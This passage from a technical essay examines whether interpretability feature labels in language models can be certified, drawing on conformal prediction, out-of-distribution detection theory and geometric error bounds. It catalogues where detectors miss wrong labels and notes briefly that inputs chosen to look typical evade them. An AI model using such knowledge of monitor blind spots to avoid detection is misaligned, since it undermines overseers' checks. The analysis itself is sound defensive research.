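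Exchangeability is otherwise a weak assumption, since it doesn't require a good model. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) points out that conformal guarantees hold even when the underlying model fits the data extremely badly. If the anomaly score were a random number, the p-values above would still be valid, but 99 percent of wrong labels would pass without an alarm. A high p-value therefore isn't evidence that a label is right, because the p-values limit false alarms on normal data, while a certificate has to limit errors among the cases that raise no alarm.

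The guarantee also holds only on average over possible reference sets, so an operator with an unlucky set can get too many false alarms for as long as they use it. Bates and colleagues construct adjusted p-values that avoid this for all but a chosen share $\delta$ of reference sets, but the adjustment makes the detector somewhat less sensitive.

#### Using known errors as the reference

To limit missed errors, the reference set has to contain some. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, do this for the answers of language models. Their method would transfer directly to feature labels. Someone checks the labels on $n$ reference activations, and each activation gets a trust score $t$, which could be the anomaly score with its sign reversed. The p-value of a new activation $j$ counts only the reference activations with wrong labels:

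$$p_j = \frac{1 + \#\{i : \text{label } i \text{ is wrong and } t_i \ge t_j\}}{n+1} .$$

A small p-value now means that few known errors looked as trustworthy as this activation. The method sorts the p-values of $m$ new activations and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $\alpha k/m$. It accepts the $k$ activations with the smallest p-values and abstains on the rest. If the reference and new activations are exchangeable, the expected share of wrong labels among the accepted activations is at most $\alpha$.

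Suppose that $n$ is 5,000, $m$ is 1,000 and $\alpha$ is 1 percent. If 500 of the new activations have p-values of 0.005 or less, the method can accept all of them. At most 24 of the 5,000 reference activations were errors with trust scores at least as high as the lowest of the 500. At that rate, 1,000 new activations would be expected to include about five such errors, which is 1 percent of the 500 accepted.

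The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a strict target needs many checked reference activations. To accept half of the new activations at $\alpha$ = 0.1 percent, the operator needs at least 1,999 of them, even if no error has a high trust score. The plain sample needs a similar number of human checks, because both methods rely on those checks for their information.

The guarantee also depends on how the checks defined "wrong". In their question-answering tests, Gui and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer. A wrong answer with similar enough wording would count as correct, and the guarantee would cover it.

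The expected share of errors is again an average over batches. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference (2026)* raises this as a limitation, because a user has one batch of accepted cases and wants to know the share of errors in it. If 95 percent of batches contained no errors and the other 5 percent contained 20 percent errors, the average would be 1 percent.

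#### Guarantees for quiet cases and for single inputs

An error rate guaranteed on average across all cases can be exceeded among the cases that a detector passes. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites an analysis of drug-discovery data in which the predictions had a nominal error rate of 1 percent, but more than 30 percent of those that singled out a drug as active were wrong. For example, if 100 of 10,000 predictions are wrong, most of those errors can fall among the 300 predictions that someone acts on.

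Selection breaks exchangeability because the selected cases differ systematically from the reference cases. Jin and Ren restore it by comparing each selected case only with reference cases that would have passed the same selection. For a feature label and a fixed threshold, this means comparing activations on which the detector is quiet with checked activations on which it was also quiet.

A user looking at one conversation would prefer a guarantee for that conversation. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference (2019)* proves that no useful method can provide such a guarantee for every possible distribution. When inputs vary continuously, a method that is valid at each individual input must return intervals of infinite expected length at almost all of them. For a yes-or-no label, the counterpart would be the answer "present or absent", which is always correct but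 uninformative. The same activation vector almost never occurs twice, so none of the checked cases matches this input exactly, and without further assumptions the user can infer nothing about it from them.

With added assumptions, a guarantee can hold at every input. Tibshirani and colleagues give the example of ordinary linear regression, whose textbook prediction interval is valid at every input if the relationship is linear and the noise is Gaussian. Nobody has a comparably trustworthy model of label errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues cover a compromise, which is to divide inputs into groups and require a guarantee for each group. If the groups are 100 subjects and each needs 3,000 checks, that takes 300,000 checks.

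### When anomaly detection is learnable

All of these guarantees require checked examples from the distribution where the user will rely on them. A detector trained only on normal data would be more convenient if it could reliably recognise everything else. Fang, Li and colleagues study when this is possible in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version of their 2022 conference paper. They call the problem learnable if a single algorithm, given enough normal data and no anomalous data, can get arbitrarily close to the performance of the best available detector for every pair of normal and anomalous distributions under consideration.

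If any pair of normal and anomalous distributions is allowed, the best detector isn't learnable from normal data alone. Suppose a combination of features appears in 1 percent of normal inputs. The best detector lets it pass if anomalies never contain it, but flags it if every anomaly contains it and anomalies are as common as normal inputs. The normal data is the same in both cases, so an algorithm trained only on that data can't produce the best detector in both.

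This example depends on overlap between normal and anomalous inputs, but Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be unlearnable even without overlap. For detectors built from standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Fang and colleagues conclude that one shouldn't expect a single algorithm to work everywhere, but they also find conditions under which detection succeeds, such as when normal and anomalous images clearly differ in both content and style.

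In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) make the results less pessimistic by distinguishing problems that can't be learned from those that may be learnable even though nobody can state in advance how much data will be enough. All rows in the table assume that normal and anomalous inputs don't overlap.

| Further assumption | Learnable with enough data? | Can the amount be known in advance? |
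|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A minimum distance separates the two | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a known maximum width |
| The density of one of them is smooth to a known degree | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a known maximum width |
| The normal region is convex (no dents or holes) | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| The normal region is convex and its distribution has a density | Yes | No |

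Under the minimum-distance assumption, every anomaly is at least a distance $\tau$ from every normal input, so any input closer than $\tau$ to a known normal example cannot be an anomaly. A detector that accepts only these inputs never misses an anomaly, and its false alarms disappear as the regions around the known examples fill the normal region.

Filling the region with data can take an impossible number of examples. Covering a 20-dimensional ball with balls of half its radius takes at least $2^{20}$ of them, or about a million, because each has only $1/2^{20}$ of the volume. In 4,096 dimensions, the minimum is $2^{4096}$, which has more than 1,200 digits. The 20-dimensional estimate may be more relevant if normal data varies in only a few dimensions at a time, as it appears to within clusters of similar inputs.

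With interference, the distance can be zero, as in the pentagon, and then no amount of data from that layer can separate the cases. Even perfect anomaly detection would not fix label errors on normal inputs.

These theorems show that normal data alone can't provide a certificate unless someone can justify an assumption about where the errors lie. They don't rule out certificates altogether, because a certificate covers a named set of inputs and doesn't need a detector that works on all inputs.

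### What a theorem about safe data proves

Chen and colleagues prove a result about their simpler detector, which compares an input's most common features with the average of the nearest cluster. They compare the fitted detector $\hat f$ with an ideal version $f^\star$, which has the cluster centres, feature mask and threshold that unlimited safe data would give. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of new safe inputs on which the two disagree is at most

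$$\eta + L\left[\rho + \sqrt{\frac{2s}{n\pi_{\min}}}\left(v + B\sqrt{2\ln\frac{4K}{\delta}}\right)\right].$$

The main ingredients are the following:

- $n$ is the number of safe training inputs, $K$ the number of clusters, and $\pi_{\min}$ the smallest cluster's share of the data.
- $s$ is the largest number of masked features that vary within any one cluster.
- $v$ and $B$ limit the typical and the maximum distance of safe inputs from their cluster's centre.
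- $L$ measures how densely safe scores crowd around the threshold, where a small error can change the decision.
- $\rho$ and $\eta$ are errors from the clustering itself, in the positions of the centres and in the assignment of new inputs to clusters.

The term with the square root halves when the data quadruples, and it depends on $s$ instead of the full size of the dictionary. This helps explain why such a detector can learn normal behaviour from a modest sample. But the theorem doesn't show that $\rho$ and $\eta$ shrink. Chen and colleagues say one has to prove or assume this separately before concluding that the fitted detector approaches the ideal one.

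The theorem also requires a clear gap in frequency between the last feature in the mask and the first one outside it. With 16,384 features, 206,000 inputs and 95 percent confidence, the gap must be at least 2.3 percentage points. The frequencies of 400 features all lie between 0 and 100 percent, so neighbouring ones differ by at most 0.25 points on average. For the largest masks in the experiments, the gap at the cut-off would have to be about nine times that, which seems unlikely.

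Even if every condition holds, the result concerns only how well two detectors agree on safe inputs. Chen and colleagues say that local sparsity alone isn't enough to determine whether the ideal detector separates safe inputs from unsafe ones. If unsafe inputs lay exactly at the cluster centres, their anomaly scores would be zero, and more safe data would only make the fitted detector reproduce those scores more closely. Controlling the false-positive rate also doesn't limit the share of unsafe inputs that pass.

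Clusters are more informative once unsafe examples are available. Suppose that unsafe and safe inputs are equally common, and that 90 percent of the unsafe inputs and 10 percent of the safe ones fall into a particular group of clusters. Flagging that group gives an error rate of 10 percent. Whenever the two kinds are equally common, the best rule based only on clusters has an error rate of $\tfrac12(1-\mathrm{TV})$, where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the shares of unsafe and safe inputs in any group of clusters. The same formula would apply to wrong and correct labels, but only after someone had checked enough of both.

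### A bound from the geometry of one activation vector

A different approach avoids probabilities and tries to limit the error in one reading directly. Suppose a user reads feature T along its own direction $d_T$, which has length 1. Let $a_T$ be the true strength of T and $r$ the part of the activation vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct. By the earlier readout formula, the error is the leak from the other dictionary features plus whatever $r$ contributes:

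$$d_T \cdot h - a_T = \underbrace{\sum_{i \ne T} z_i (d_T \cdot d_i)}_{\text{leak } L_T} + \; d_T \cdot r .$$

A dot product with a direction of length 1 can't exceed the length of the other vector. The error in the reading is therefore at most

$$|d_T \cdot h - a_T| \le |L_T| + \|r\| .$$

If the SAE uses a separate reading direction $u_T$, scaled so that $u_T \cdot d_T = 1$, the second term becomes $\|u_T\|\,\|r\|$, which is at least as large as before.

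Suppose, using invented numbers, that the SAE leaves 20 percent of the squared length of $h$ unexplained. Then $\|r\|$ is $\sqrt{0.2}$ times the length of $h$, or about 45 percent of it. If 100 perpendicular features are active at strength 1, the explained part has length 10, $h$ has length 11.2, and $r$ has length 5, so the bound allows an error five times the strength of the feature. To reduce the second term to a cut-off of 0.5, the SAE would have to explain 99.75 percent of the squared length.

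This worst case occurs only if $r$ points entirely along $d_T$. If $r$ pointed in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, it would contribute about 0.08 to the reading instead of 5. A user who has the vector and its reconstruction can compute $d_T \cdot r$ directly, because $r$ is their difference. The length of $r$ matters mainly when the user knows only how well the SAE reconstructs on average.

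The exact calculation splits the reading into contributions from T, other dictionary features and the unexplained part, but it can't show whether the unexplained part's contribution is an error. That contribution may be a leak from a feature that the dictionary lacks, or it may belong to T because the SAE underestimated T's strength.

The derivation also assumes that the SAE's strengths are right, which is a more serious problem. When two non-neighbouring features of the pentagon are active, an SAE can rebuild the vector perfectly from the absent feature between them. Substituting the SAE's own strength for $a_T$ then gives no leak and no unexplained part, so the bound is zero even though the label is wrong.

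One would need to know that no equally simple set of features could have produced the vector. A standard result on sparse representations guarantees this when the number of active features is less than

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the largest absolute overlap between any two directions in the dictionary. For the pentagon, $\mu$ is 0.81 and the limit is 1.1, so the guarantee covers one active feature but not two. For 16,384 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, $\mu$ is about 0.09 and the guarantee covers about half a dozen. In the Gemma Scope dictionary that Wilkinson and Anley measured, where the closest neighbour had an average cosine of 0.49, it covers a single active feature at most.

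The guarantee is pessimistic because it must hold for the worst possible set of features. Most sets of 100 random directions could probably be identified correctly. But relying on this replaces the guarantee with a probability, and estimating that probability for a real network requires checking a sample of cases.

### Failures that raise no alarm

The detector can't flag some wrong labels because their errors involve nothing unusual. The most ordinary case is a label that is wrong on common data. A feature labelled "text in French" might also fire on French surnames in English text. As with common interference, the reference record would make such activations look normal. Common errors are easy to find by other means, though. If the label is wrong on 5 percent of activations, a random sample of 100 has a 99.4 percent chance of including at least one error, and someone can then correct the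 label. So the detector doesn't need to catch these errors, but for these labels, a certificate that relies on the detector without a check of ordinary data will be wrong.

A concept missing from the dictionary is harder to find. Suppose a missing feature overlaps with T by 0.6 and is active at strength 1. T's reading is then 0.6, above a cut-off of 0.5, and if T often occurs in such texts, the combination looks familiar. The reconstruction error may not rise noticeably, although people usually cite it as the way to catch this problem. Attributing 0.6 to T leaves a vector of length 0.8 unexplained. If the unexplained part normally has length 5 and points in an unrelated direction, its length rises only to 5.06.

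The reply is stronger for a concept that recurs. If an operator collects 400 inputs on which T's label seems wrong and averages their unexplained parts, the unrelated portions shrink to about 0.25, while the shared portion stays at 0.8. The missing feature's direction then stands out, and the operator can add it to the dictionary, though this doesn't help with the first few occurrences.

In other cases the feature works properly, but its boundary differs from that of the human concept. A feature labelled "medical advice" may fire at full strength on advice about a sick dog, alongside the features that usually accompany it and without any interference. Similarly, Shaheen and Mendelson's detector accepted articles on technology companies' earnings as business news. A sensible response is to test the label on borderline cases and rewrite it to describe what the feature does. "Advice about health,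 including animals" might be more accurate. This works if the user can change which concept they ask about. If a policy depends on the original human concept, certifying the label requires people's judgements on cases near that concept's boundary, because nothing inside the network determines where people draw it.

Finally, someone may choose inputs to look typical, which breaks the assumption that new cases resemble the checked ones. The best response is to exclude such inputs from the named set and protect against them by other means.
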